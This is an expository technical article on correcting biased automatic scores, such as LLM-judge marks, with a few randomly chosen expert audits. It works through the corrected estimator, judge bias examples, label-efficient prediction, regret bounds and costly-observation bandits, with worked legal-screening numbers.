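# Combining cheap immediate feedback with scarce, slow expert audits

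## The problem, and how a few audits correct a biased signal

People who train or evaluate AI systems usually have two ways to measure how good the outputs are. An automatic score is immediate and nearly free, but it may be systematically wrong. Expert judgement is the standard they care about, but it is slow and too expensive to collect for more than a few outputs. Pollsters, medical researchers and call-centre managers face the same problem, and the methods for combining the two signals come largely from survey statistics and the theory of learning algorithms.

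Suppose an AI system has written 10,000 answers to legal questions. A second language model, the judge, follows a written instruction and marks each answer 1 (acceptable) or 0 (not acceptable) within seconds. A lawyer has time to read 200. Each answer is one *round*, the general word for a decision or output that somebody could judge, and T is the number of rounds, here 10,000. The judge's mark is the *proxy*, F, a cheap signal that is available immediately on every round but may be biased, noisy or both. Asking the lawyer to read one answer is an *audit*, and the lawyer's judgment of that answer is the *verdict*, Y. The *audit budget*, B, is 200. The system's true quality is the average verdict the lawyer would give over all 10,000 answers. If the lawyer takes a week to return a verdict and the system answers 3,000 more questions in that time, the verdict has a *delay* of 3,000 rounds.

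Human review can cost far more than a judge's score, even for routine work. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of one cent for a judge's score and 20 cents for a human review. At those prices, reviewing 10,000 answers costs $100 with the judge and $2,000 with humans, and a lawyer charges far more than 20 cents an answer. Time is often a tighter limit than money. Ao and colleagues note that a call-centre supervisor may review only a few dozen calls a day out of thousands.

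The developer may want only to measure this one system, but often also has to choose between versions of it. Each version is called an *arm*, and K is the number of arms, so three versions give K = 3. Each question goes to only one version, so nobody learns how the others would have answered it. A learning problem with this restriction is called a *bandit*. An *adviser* is one of N prediction rules that a learner can follow, such as "send tax questions to version 2 and the rest to version 1". (The literature calls such a rule an "expert" or "policy", but "expert" could be confused with the lawyer.) The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If following the best adviser throughout would have produced 2,000 unacceptable answers and the learner produced 2,300, its regret is 300. The lawyer's standard defines the loss, so a learner that follows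 the judge's marks can get excellent marks and still have a large regret.

### Noise and bias

A judge may score the same answer differently on two occasions, or a batch may happen to contain easy questions. These errors raise some scores and lower others, so averaging more scores reduces their effect. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average it estimates, equals the standard deviation of a single score divided by the square root of the number of scores. For scores of 0 and 1 that average 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.40, so the standard error is 0.04 with 100 scores and 0.004 with 10,000.

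Collecting more marks does not reduce bias. If the judge passes too many answers, so that its average is 0.12 above the lawyer's, more marks bring the average closer to 0.80 instead of the true 0.68, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Measured in standard errors, the bias is 0.12 × √n / 0.40, where n is the number of marks. It therefore grows with the square root of n, from 3 standard errors at 100 marks to 30 at 10,000. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same square-root growth for election polls in a close race, if the share of voters polled and the link between voting intention and willingness to respond stay constant.

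The best-documented case comes from vaccination surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points in mid-May 2021. Its April estimate was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would typically give. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by postal address, was 4.2 points off in May, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey was biased partly because it had too few respondents without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated. Its bias had been only a few points in January, so a correction measured only then would have been badly out of date by spring.

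A bias that is equal for every arm does little harm to a comparison, since it cancels in the difference. There is little reason to expect equal bias from language-model judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists their known biases towards longer answers, confident answers, answers in a certain position, and the judge's own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that language models judging medical answers rank those from their own exact model higher than other judges rank the same answers. The study involved no physicians, so some of this preference may be deserved.

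When a judge's bias differs between two systems, it can favor the worse one, and collecting more scores can make that mistake more likely. Suppose system A has a true quality of 0.70 and system B 0.68. The judge scores A correctly on average but gives B 0.05 too much, so B's scores average 0.73. With 100 answers from each system, noise is large compared with the false gap of 0.03, and the judge's averages put B ahead about 68% of the time. This rises to 93% with 1,000 answers from each and to near certainty with 10,000, because more answers reduce the noise but not the bias. Ao and colleagues prove more generally that no number of proxy scores can identify the best arm if the bias may differ between arms.

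Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. However, one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 3 lower than Qwen by 0.127 (95% interval 0.079 to 0.173). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored Gemma 3 lower by 0.115, even though the two belong to the same model family. A judge's model family is evidently not enough to predict which way it will err.

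A judge can agree well with human raters and still produce a spurious finding. Arawjo took 860 essays by learners of English, on four topics, which trained raters had already scored. Six language models from six providers scored them again, and their average served as the judge. On a random 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the raters, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66, which by convention counts as "substantial". A standard test on the panel's scores then found a difference between topics with a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while the same test on the human scores found no significant difference (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated one topic by 0.15 of a point on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. Errors that small barely lower a measure of agreement, but 860 essays are enough for a test to detect them. Averaging the six models'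 scores reduces the errors peculiar to each model but not the ones they share.

### The corrected estimate

The lawyer's 200 verdicts can repair the judge's average. For each answer the developer tosses a weighted coin that comes up "audit" with probability q, the *audit probability*. Let A be 1 if the lawyer reads the answer and 0 otherwise. The *residual* is the verdict minus the proxy on the same round, Y − F. The *corrected estimate* for the round is

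F + (A/q)(Y − F).

If the lawyer does not read the answer, the second term is zero and the estimate is the judge's mark. If she does, the residual is weighted by 1/q. With q = 0.02, it counts fifty times, once for its own round and 49 times for rounds she did not read. Averaging the corrected estimates over all T rounds gives an estimate of true quality.

If we fix the judge's mark F in one round and the verdict Y that the lawyer would give if asked, only the coin is random. Since A equals 1 with probability q, the average value of A/q is exactly 1, and the average value of the whole expression is F + (Y − F) = Y. This holds however inaccurate the judge is, even if it marks at random.

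The corrected estimate is guaranteed to match the verdict only on average. Suppose the judge passes an answer that the lawyer would fail, so F = 1 and Y = 0. The corrected estimate is 1 with probability 0.98 and 1 − 50 = −49 with probability 0.02. Its average is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, which equals the lawyer's verdict. Neither possible value is near 0, however, so the formula is useful only when the estimates are added up over many rounds.

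Statisticians have long used expressions related to this one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the version in which the expert labels a random sample of fixed size, and notes that, for a mean, this is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) lets the audit probability vary from round to round. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw average of an imperfect language-model judge's scores is biased, while the corrected average is unbiased at every sample size. A learning algorithm can use the expression too. The one in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) substitutes it for the missing verdict on each round when updating the weight given to each adviser.

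### What the coin must satisfy

The audit probability may depend on anything known when the developer randomly decides whether to audit an answer, including the question, the answer and the judge's mark, but not on the expert's verdict. The proxy also has to be fixed beforehand. Arawjo warns against reading the audited disagreements, rewording the judge's instructions and then using the same audits for the correction. The judge would then fit the audited answers, and the residuals would understate its error on the others.

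The correction also requires knowing q, the probability that an answer is audited. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 answers concern tax law, where the judge's marks exceed the lawyer's by 0.40 on average, and that the average excess on the other 8,000 is 0.05. The overall excess is 0.12. A developer who distrusts the tax answers has the lawyer read 100 of them and 100 of the rest. The plain average of the 200 residuals is then −0.225, almost twice the true figure, because tax answers make up half of the audits but only a fifth of all answers. Weighting each residual by the inverse of its audit probability, which is 0.05 for tax answers and 0.0125 for the others, corrects the proportions and gives −0.12. If the lawyer had simply picked answers that interested her, the audit probabilities would be unknown, and nobody could make this correction or tell from the 200 residuals that −0.225 was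 wrong.

Finally, q must be above zero wherever the residual matters. If the lawyer reads only tax answers, the correction can remove at most their share of the error, 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. The judge's mean of 0.80 then falls to 0.72, not 0.68, even if the lawyer reads every tax answer. A group of answers on which judge and lawyer always agree needs no audits, but that agreement can only be established by auditing some of them. Ao and colleagues therefore assume a minimum audit probability, so that every recognisable type of case has some chance of being audited.

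### What a small q costs

Rare audits leave the estimate unbiased and make it less precise. In the formula that Zrnic and Candès give, the variance of the averaged corrected estimate (the square of its standard error) is

(1/T) × [ variance of Y + average of (Y − F)² × (1/q − 1) ].

The factor 1/q − 1 is 1 when the lawyer reads half the answers, 49 when she reads one in fifty and 999 when she reads one in a thousand. Because this factor multiplies the squared residual, a low audit probability works well only when the proxy stays close to the verdict. Spreading audits evenly is therefore rarely the best choice, a topic for the discussion of measurement methods.

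For the legal answers, the judge's mean over all 10,000 is 0.80. The lawyer reads 200 of them and agrees with the judge on 172. She fails 26 that the judge passed and passes 2 that it failed. The residuals sum to −24, with a mean of −0.12 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The corrected value is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

For a fixed number of audits, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the standard error as the square root of the residual's variance divided by the number of audits plus the proxy's variance divided by the number of proxy scores. Here that is the square root of 0.35²/200 + 0.40²/10,000, or about 0.025, which gives a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.73. (Deciding whether to audit each answer by a separate coin toss, instead of drawing exactly 200, raises the standard error to about 0.026.) The 200 verdicts alone would give a standard error of 0.033. To reach 0.025 without the judge,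 the lawyer would have to read about 350 answers, some 150 more than she did with it, even though the judge is wrong by 0.12 on average.

The number of audits needed depends on the spread of the residual and hardly at all on the size of the bias. If a judge scoring on a continuous scale overrated every answer by exactly 0.12, the residual would have no spread, and a single audit would reveal the full error. If the residual varies more than the verdicts themselves, which in this example means a standard deviation above 0.47, the correction does worse than the verdicts alone. Chen and colleagues discuss a variant with a tunable weight on the proxy, and this weight can shrink to zero when the proxy is useless.

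Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the audits. Another million answers marked by the judge would leave the standard error at about 0.025, while increasing the audits from 200 to 800 would reduce it to 0.013. The standard error depends on the number of audits and very little on the share of rounds audited. The same 200 audits would work almost as well for a system that had written a million answers, if the lawyer's sample came from all of them.

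An unbiased estimator is right on average over all possible draws of audits, but with a very poor judge, the estimate from a single draw can still be far off. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted variant correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 0.149 instead of the true 0.048. Doubling the number of verdicts only moved the estimate to 0.142, and both intervals lay entirely above the true difference. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases, whichever estimator produced it.

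The correction also only moves the estimate to the lawyer's standard, so if two lawyers would reach different verdicts, their disagreement stays in the result. According to Arawjo, the raters may be noisy as long as the items they see are chosen at random, but the method cannot make them agree.

### Correction and deterrence

So far the audits have only changed a number. Lee and Kosorok assume in their model that acquiring a verdict has no effect on later questions or outcomes. That seems right for a fixed program, because the judge marks the next answer the same way whether or not the lawyer read the last one.

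Unlike the judge, people may mark more carefully when they know they could be audited. Suppose the firm replaces the judge with paralegals paid by the answer, who can save time by marking without reading. If the firm announces that a lawyer will reread a random 2% of the answers and fine careless marking, some paralegals will start to read. The audits then improve the 98% of marks that no lawyer checks, even if nobody computes a corrected estimate. This effect is deterrence, which is calculated very differently from correction and doesn't involve the standard error of the residual. If a careless mark saves a paralegal the equivalent of one dollar, and the lawyer recognises every careless mark she rereads, the expected fine for each careless mark is 2% of the full fine, so a paralegal who weighs only the money will read the answers once the fine exceeds $50.

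Correction works even if the supplier of the signals doesn't know about the audits, but deterrence works only if the supplier knows about them, can do better and wants to avoid the penalty. Both fail if the supplier can tell in advance which rounds the expert will see. For example, paralegals who learn which files go to the lawyer can read those carefully and guess at the rest. The residuals on audited rounds will then be close to zero, so the correction will leave the worthless marks almost unchanged, and the fine won't deter the paralegals from guessing.

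When a supplier reacts, old residuals also predict new ones poorly. A similar problem arises, even with no person reacting, when a developer trains a system on the judge's marks, because training pushes the system towards whatever the judge overrates. *Overoptimisation* is training that keeps raising the proxy while the expert's verdict gets worse. A bias of 0.12 before training is a poor guide to the bias afterwards, so the audits have to continue.

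### Timing, assumptions and aims

Methods that use the corrected estimate, or something close to it, still differ in how many audits they need and which rounds they audit. Much depends on when they decide whether to audit. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a random sample drawn without regard to the proxy. Ao and colleagues, like Lee and Kosorok, let the algorithm set q after it receives the proxy, so it can send the expert to the rounds where the proxy is least reliable.

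Methods also differ in what they assume about the proxy's bias. Ao and colleagues allow it to be unknown and to vary with the arm and the question. Other procedures save audits by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system under comparison, which is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. In Fiedler's biology case they were not, and the correction moved the gap from a raw value of −0.127 to −0.330, further from the true value of +0.048.

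They also minimise different things. Someone measuring a single system wants the smallest standard error from B audits. Lee and Kosorok fix B and minimise regret over T rounds. Ao and colleagues fix the acceptable probability of choosing the wrong arm and minimise the total cost of proxy scores and audits. An audit can be worth paying for under one of these aims but not another. If every adviser would send a question to the same version of the system, the lawyer's verdict on the answer makes the estimate of that version's quality more precise but does not help the learner choose between advisers.

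## Label-efficient prediction, where the true outcome is seen on few rounds

A learner with no proxy can still use the corrected estimate by setting F to zero. The formula then becomes (A/q)Y, which is the verdict divided by the audit probability on audited rounds and zero on all others. Learning theorists have studied this case since 1997 under the name *label-efficient prediction*, where "label" means a verdict. Their learners have no proxy, so they get no feedback on rounds without an audit. Their results show how well a learner can do with audits alone, which gives a baseline for judging how much a proxy helps.

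Suppose a firm must release or hold back 100,000 AI-written answers to legal questions, one at a time (T = 100,000). Its advisers are ten automatic screening rules (N = 10), each of which predicts whether a lawyer would accept the answer. On each round the learner follows one rule, and its loss is 1 if the lawyer would have decided differently and 0 otherwise. The lawyer can read 1,000 answers (B = 1,000). Since the firm records every rule's prediction, it can use one verdict from the lawyer to score all ten rules. In a bandit problem, it could score only the rule the learner followed.

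### With one perfect adviser

Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, introduced the problem in its simplest form, where the learner knows that at least one adviser is always right but not which one. Each time the learner sees the true outcome, it can permanently eliminate every adviser that was wrong on that round.

Their basic algorithm follows the majority of the remaining advisers. When these disagree, it asks for the verdict with probability q = B/T. Whenever it asks after a wrong prediction, at least half of the remaining advisers drop out, which can happen at most log₂ N times. Before each such occasion the algorithm makes, on average, at most 1/q − 1 mistakes that no audit catches. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most (T − B)(log₂ N)/B, or 329 for the ten screening rules. (Helmbold and Panizza do not count a wrong prediction as a mistake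 if the learner asked on that round, because it may be able to wait for the answer before acting.)

With enough advisers, no learner that follows the majority can do much better. Suppose the learner has B audits and 3B advisers, and the T rounds are split into 3B equal blocks. In each block a different adviser predicts 1 while all the others predict 0. One adviser, drawn at random, is always right. An audit usually rules out only one adviser. The learner gets every round wrong in the block where the perfect adviser disagrees with the others, unless it audits during that block, and with B audits its chance of doing so is at most one in three. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least 2/3 × T/(3B) = 2T/(9B).

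Both bounds on mistakes fall in proportion to 1/B, so doubling the number of audits halves them. This rate depends on one adviser always being right. When every adviser is sometimes wrong, a single mistake is only weak evidence against an adviser, so the learner has to compare error rates.

### The algorithm without a perfect adviser

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, dropped the assumption of a perfect adviser and determined how small the regret can be for a fixed number of audits. The textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, gives the algorithm with its constants. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1. On every round the learner

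1. picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it;
2. tosses a coin that comes up "audit" with probability q = B/T;
3. if the coin comes up "audit", obtains the verdict, works out the loss ℓ of every adviser (a number from 0 to 1), and multiplies each adviser's weight by exp(−ηℓ/q);
4. otherwise leaves the weights as they are.

The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner reacts to a verdict. The recommended value is √(2B ln N)/T, which is about 0.00068 for the screening rules. With q = 0.01, a rule that errs on an audited round loses 6.6% of its weight, so a rule with ten more audited errors than another has about half the other's weight.

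The algorithm needs no assumption about how the verdicts arise. An opponent may even choose them in response to the learner's past choices and coin tosses, as long as the opponent can't foresee the next toss. If the lawyer instead read every hundredth answer on a fixed schedule, the worst rule could be right on exactly those answers and wrong on the other 99%, and the learner would end up trusting it.

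A variant that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call "lazy" keeps following the same adviser until the next audit, so it changes adviser at most once per audit. It has the same bound on expected regret as long as the outcomes do not depend on the learner's choices. The variant helps if switching is expensive, for example because the firm has to install a different system for each adviser.

### Where the bound comes from

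The proof tracks the total weight of all advisers, W, which starts at N. An adviser's estimated loss on a round, ℓ̃, is ℓ/q if the lawyer reads the answer and 0 if she does not. Averaged over the coin toss, ℓ̃ equals ℓ.

If some adviser is good, W cannot fall very far. After T rounds, adviser i has weight exp(−ηL̃ᵢ), where L̃ᵢ is the sum of its estimated losses. The total is at least as large as any one of its parts, so

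ln(final W / N) ≥ −ηL̃ᵢ − ln N.

If the learner does badly, on the other hand, W must fall. In a single round it shrinks by the factor Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓ̃ᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of following adviser i. Two standard inequalities, e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 and ln(1 + x) ≤ x, show that the logarithm of this factor is at most

−η Σ pᵢℓ̃ᵢ + (η²/2) Σ pᵢℓ̃ᵢ².

No estimated loss exceeds 1/q, so ℓ̃ᵢ² is at most ℓ̃ᵢ/q. Let L̃ be the learner's own estimated loss, which is Σ pᵢℓ̃ᵢ added up over all rounds. Adding the logarithms, combining them with the first inequality and dividing by η gives

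L̃ − L̃ᵢ ≤ (η/2q) L̃ + (ln N)/η.

The last step is to average over the coin tosses. Estimated losses then turn into true losses, and the learner's true loss cannot exceed T. Hence

expected regret ≤ ηT/(2q) + (ln N)/η.

The first term is large when η is large, because the learner then overreacts to single audits. The second is large when η is small, because the learner then takes too long to abandon bad advisers. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(2q ln N / T). With q = B/T this gives

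expected regret ≤ T√(2 ln N / B).

For the screening rules, the bound is 100,000 × √(4.605/1,000), or about 6,790 more mistakes than the best rule makes. If the lawyer read all 100,000 answers, the bound would be about 679. Reading only 1% of them makes the bound ten times larger because of the factor 1/q in the first term, which also inflates the variance of the corrected estimate.

Dividing the bound by T gives √(2 ln N / B), or 6.8 mistakes per 100 answers. Like the standard error of the corrected estimate, this depends on the number of audits, not on T or the share of rounds audited. To lower the guarantee to 1 mistake per 100 answers, the lawyer would have to read about 46,000 answers. The number of rules matters much less. With 1,000 rules instead of ten, the bound for 1,000 audits rises only from 6.8 to 11.8 mistakes per 100 answers.

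### Why no learner can do much better

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove a lower bound that applies to every learner. In the simplest version there are two advisers: one always predicts "accept" and the other always predicts "reject". A fair coin, tossed once in secret, decides which is better. The better adviser is right on each round with probability 1/2 + ε, and the other with probability 1/2 − ε.

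Each round in which the learner follows the worse adviser adds 2ε to its expected regret, and the learner can identify that adviser only from verdicts. This is like telling a coin with bias ε from one with the opposite bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. If ε = 1/(4√B), B verdicts are too few to do this reliably, and the learner follows the worse adviser with probability at least 0.28 on each round. Its expected regret over T rounds is therefore at least T × 2ε × 0.28 = 0.14 T/√B.

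With 1,000 audits, ε is 0.008, so the two advisers are right 50.8% and 49.2% of the time. Over 100,000 rounds, the worse adviser makes about 1,580 more mistakes than the better one, and the learner's expected regret is at least 443. The upper bound for two advisers is about 3,720, roughly eight times the lower bound.

For more advisers, the proof sorts the rounds into log₂ N categories, each with its own secret coin, and has one adviser for every possible combination of answers. A verdict in one category gives no information about the other coins, so each coin gets only about B/log₂ N verdicts. The resulting lower bound is 0.038 T√(log₂ N / B), valid when N is a power of 2 and B is at least about 2 log₂ N. It depends on T, B and N in the same way as the upper bound but is about 30 times smaller. A better algorithm could therefore improve only the constant, if it must handle every possible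 sequence of verdicts.

### A hard cap, and very small budgets

A coin with probability B/T produces B audits on average. For the screening rules the standard deviation is 31 audits, so in about half of all runs the lawyer would have to read more than 1,000 answers. If she cannot, the firm has to lower q. The textbook sets q to (B − √(2B ln(4/δ)))/T, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, q falls from 0.0100 to 0.0091 and the expected number of audits falls to 906.

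That adjustment is cheap, but the guarantee that goes with it is much weaker. A bound on expected regret allows very bad luck in some runs, especially against an opponent who reacts to the learner. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore prove a second bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays within B audits and its regret never exceeds

2T√(ln N / B) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / B).

For the screening rules this comes to about 58,700 mistakes in 100,000 rounds, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering this figure to 10,000 would take about 34,000 audits. The lower bounds do not show that regret this large can occur, and the constants probably reflect the method of proof. Still, a firm that needs a guarantee for its own single run gets only a weak one from 1,000 audits.

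In the long run, far fewer audits are enough to make the regret per round vanish. For the expected regret, the number of audits only has to keep growing with T, however slowly. Hannan consistency is a stronger requirement, under which the average regret must go to zero with probability 1 as T goes to infinity. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that about (ln T)(ln ln T)² audits in the first T rounds are enough for this. The textbook relaxes this to any number that grows faster than log T × log log T.

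The proof divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last, and restarts the algorithm in each. There are about log₂ T periods, and each needs only slightly more than log log T audits to keep the chance of failure small enough. The product log₂ T × log₂ log₂ T is 67 for 100,000 rounds and 147 for a billion. These numbers show how fast the budget must grow, but they are not recommended budgets, because with 67 audits the bound on expected regret for the screening rules is still 26 mistakes per 100 answers.

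### A price on each audit

Often the firm has no fixed budget and pays for each audit. Let c be the price of an audit, measured in mistakes, so that c = 3 means that an audit costs as much as three wrong decisions. The firm then wants to minimise

T√(2 ln N / B) + cB.

Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives B = (T√(ln N / 2) / c)^(2/3). The total is then 3cB, which is of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3) for fixed N. Two thirds of it is regret and one third is the cost of the audits.

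When an audit costs as much as one mistake (c = 1), the best budget for the screening rules is about 2,260 audits, and the total cost is about 6,770. If audits cost eight times as much, the best budget falls to a quarter of that and the total cost doubles. A budget of 1,000 audits is best when an audit costs as much as 3.4 mistakes. Auditing every item is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than about 0.0034 of a mistake.

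Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, found the same rate in a harder problem. On each round, their learner chooses one of K arms and sees its reward only if it pays c. One motivation is moderating short-lived messages, where software has to decide at once and only a human can say later whether the decision was correct. They prove that regret plus payments is at least of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3) for every algorithm.

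The exponents come from balancing two losses. Suppose one arm is better than the rest by ε, and each observation adds c to the learner's loss. Finding the better arm takes about 1/ε² observations, which adds c/ε². Ignoring the difference adds about εT over T rounds. At ε = (c/T)^(1/3), both losses are c^(1/3) T^(2/3), so the learner loses about that much either way.

In the problem Tucker and colleagues study, a payment reveals one arm's reward, while a verdict on a screening decision scores every adviser. Their lower bound therefore does not by itself rule out a lower total of audit charges and regret for the screening rules. The textbook's lower bound does, at least for a learner that fixes its number of audits in advance, because adding cB to 0.14 T/√B and minimising over B again gives a total of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3).

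The simplest algorithm that Tucker and colleagues propose runs an ordinary bandit method, observing every reward for about the first (T/c)^(2/3) rounds and none afterwards. This works because they assume that each arm's reward distribution does not change. Where the advisers' quality may drift, or an opponent may interfere, the learner has to spread its audits over the whole run, because it will not detect changes that happen after it stops auditing.

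They also test rules that use the results so far to determine when to stop paying for observations. One rule stops once no arm can plausibly be better than the current choice by more than (8c ln(2KT/δ)/T)^(1/3), because measuring a smaller difference would cost more than the regret from ignoring it. With ten arms, 100,000 rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.11. Another rule pays for an observation only if it would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than its price, c.

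In simulations with two arms, the fixed initial stretch led to the same loss however much the arms' average rewards differed. The second adaptive rule did at least as well as the first, and clearly better when the arms were close. An older heuristic stopped requesting outcomes sooner and more often settled on the wrong arm, which was an advantage only in short runs or when the arms were nearly equal. On click data from Yahoo's front page, the second rule did as well as a regression model trained on all the data with no charge for observing outcomes. Tucker and colleagues offer no proof for the version of the rule used there.

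### When fewer audits are enough

The lower bounds concern the hardest sequences of verdicts, and real ones may be easier, for example when one adviser is almost always right. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state a regret bound of order √(T L ln(NT) / B) + T ln(NT)/B, where L is the number of mistakes the best adviser makes. When L = 0, only the second term remains, and regret again falls in proportion to 1/B, as in Helmbold and Panizza.

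*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives an algorithm that has lower regret when the best adviser's losses vary little, even if they are not small. Its regret is of order √(QT ln N / B), where Q is the sum of the squared differences between the best adviser's loss on each round and its average loss. Q replaces one factor of T under the root. If information has a price, T^(2/3) becomes (QT)^(1/3). If an audit reveals only the loss of the chosen arm, K replaces ln N, so regret grows faster with the number of arms.

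These results are about very long runs. For ten advisers, 100,000 rounds and 1,000 audits, the constants in Mitra and Gopalan's theorem give a bound above two million mistakes, which is more than the number of rounds.

A more practical idea is to save the audits for rounds on which the advisers disagree, since the other verdicts do not help the learner choose between them. Helmbold and Panizza's algorithm already requests audits more often when the remaining advisers are evenly split. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) worked out how many audits this can save when no adviser is perfect and every prediction is yes or no.

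Let s be the share of the total weight held by advisers that predict "accept". The learner predicts "accept" with probability s and asks for the verdict with probability

q = 4s(1 − s) + η/3,

or 1 if that is smaller. An even split gives q = 1, so the learner always asks. At 90% agreement q is about 0.36, and at 99% it is about 0.04. As before, the learner divides each observed loss by q. Castro and colleagues derived the formula by looking for the smallest audit probability that leaves the usual proof intact. The small addition η/3 makes the simple expression large enough in every case.

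With this rule the expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), exactly the standard bound for a learner that sees every verdict. For the screening rules it is 339. (The figure of 679 for full auditing, given earlier, comes from a looser inequality.)

Unlike the coin with fixed probability B/T, which limits the number of audits and lets the regret grow, this method limits the regret by requesting as many audits as it needs. If the advisers stay evenly split, it requests one on nearly every round. By the lower bound, any learner with such low regret must do the same on the hardest sequences. A lawyer with time for only 1,000 answers might use them up early, and the guarantee no longer holds after that.

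To show that the number of audits can be small, Castro and colleagues must assume that one adviser's expected loss is lower than each of the others' by at least Δ on every round, whatever has happened before. They can relax this so that the best adviser emerges only after some time. As the weight collects on the best adviser, s moves towards 0 or 1 and the learner requests audits less and less often. The expected number of audits is of order √T/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors.

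The constants are again large. With ten advisers and 100,000 rounds, the bound on the number of audits exceeds 100,000 even for Δ = 0.5, so it does not prove that the method saves any audits. With ten million rounds and the same Δ, the bound is about 1.8 million.

The evidence that selective learning saves verdicts at ordinary problem sizes comes from their simulations, which had 50,000 rounds, 225 advisers and 500 repetitions. Each round presented a random number between 0 and 1, and each adviser predicted "1" if the number was above its own threshold. The correct threshold was 0.5, but the verdicts were noisy, especially for numbers close to it. In the harder of two settings, even the best adviser was wrong on 37.5% of rounds. The selective learner used far fewer than 50,000 verdicts, and its regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every verdict. After n verdicts,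 the selective learner's excess error per round fell roughly as 1/n, compared with n^(−2/3) for the learner that saw every verdict.

The learner could save audits because neighbouring advisers hardly ever disagree, and when they do, choosing the wrong one adds little loss. The assumption about Δ does not explain this success, because the adviser next to the best one had a threshold only 1/224 away, which in the harder setting changes the expected loss by about 0.00001. Screening rules that differ only in how strict they are would resemble this case, but ten unrelated rules that often contradict each other would not.

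Auditing by disagreement can also miss errors that all the rules share. If all ten rules accept a certain kind of bad answer, the learner rarely sends it to the lawyer, and the firm releases bad answers. This does not increase the learner's regret, which compares it only with the ten rules. Measuring the system's true quality therefore requires auditing some of the rounds on which the rules agree.

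### Asking before acting

So far, the lawyer's verdict has come after the learner's decision, so it could only improve later decisions. If she can answer at once, the learner can ask her first and do what she says. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement, motivated by content moderation in which human reviewers decide about some posts and an algorithm decides about the rest. On up to B rounds, the learner asks which action is best and takes it.

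Suppose first that the learner sees the losses of all N actions after every round, whether or not it makes a query. Over T rounds, its regret without queries is of order √T. With B queries on randomly chosen rounds, its regret is at most (T ln N)/B when that is smaller than the bound without queries, √(T ln N). For T = 100,000 and N = 10, the bound is 480 without queries, 230 with 1,000 queries, and 23 with 10,000.

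Correct decisions on 1% of the rounds can halve the bound because regret compares the learner with the best *fixed* adviser, which is itself wrong on some rounds. Let G be the number of mistakes that adviser makes on rounds where another action would have been right. Querying a random share B/T of the rounds lets the learner avoid about (B/T)G of these mistakes. The weighting algorithm, applied to each action's loss in excess of the best on that round, has a regret of about ηG + (ln N)/η. With η = B/T, the avoided mistakes cancel the first term, leaving a bound of (T ln N)/B that does not depend on G.

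If the learner sees losses only on the rounds where it asks, it must again divide them by B/T, which turns the first term into ηGT/B. The saving cancels this term only if η is as small as (B/T)², and the regret is then of order (T² ln N)/B². The ordinary T√(ln N / B) is smaller, and so still applies, until B reaches about T^(2/3), or roughly 2,260 queries for the screening rules once the factor ln N is included.

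Asking before acting improves the rate only above that point, where the advantage grows quickly. With 10,000 verdicts received after acting, the bound for the screening rules is 2,150. With 10,000 answers received before acting, it is about 460, allowing for a factor of 2 in the theorem of Russo and colleagues. They also prove that neither rate can be improved, even if the losses come from a fixed distribution.

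*Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) settled the bandit case, which earlier work had left open. The answer depends on whether the arms' rewards are independent of each other. If they are, and each arm's distribution stays the same, the regret over T rounds with B queries is of order T/B or √(T − B), whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. A simple algorithm achieves this by querying on the first B rounds, ignoring what they reveal, and then running a bandit method that takes the variance of the rewards into account. High variance slows learning but also makes each query more valuable, because the best arm on a given round then often beats the arm that is best on average by a wide margin.

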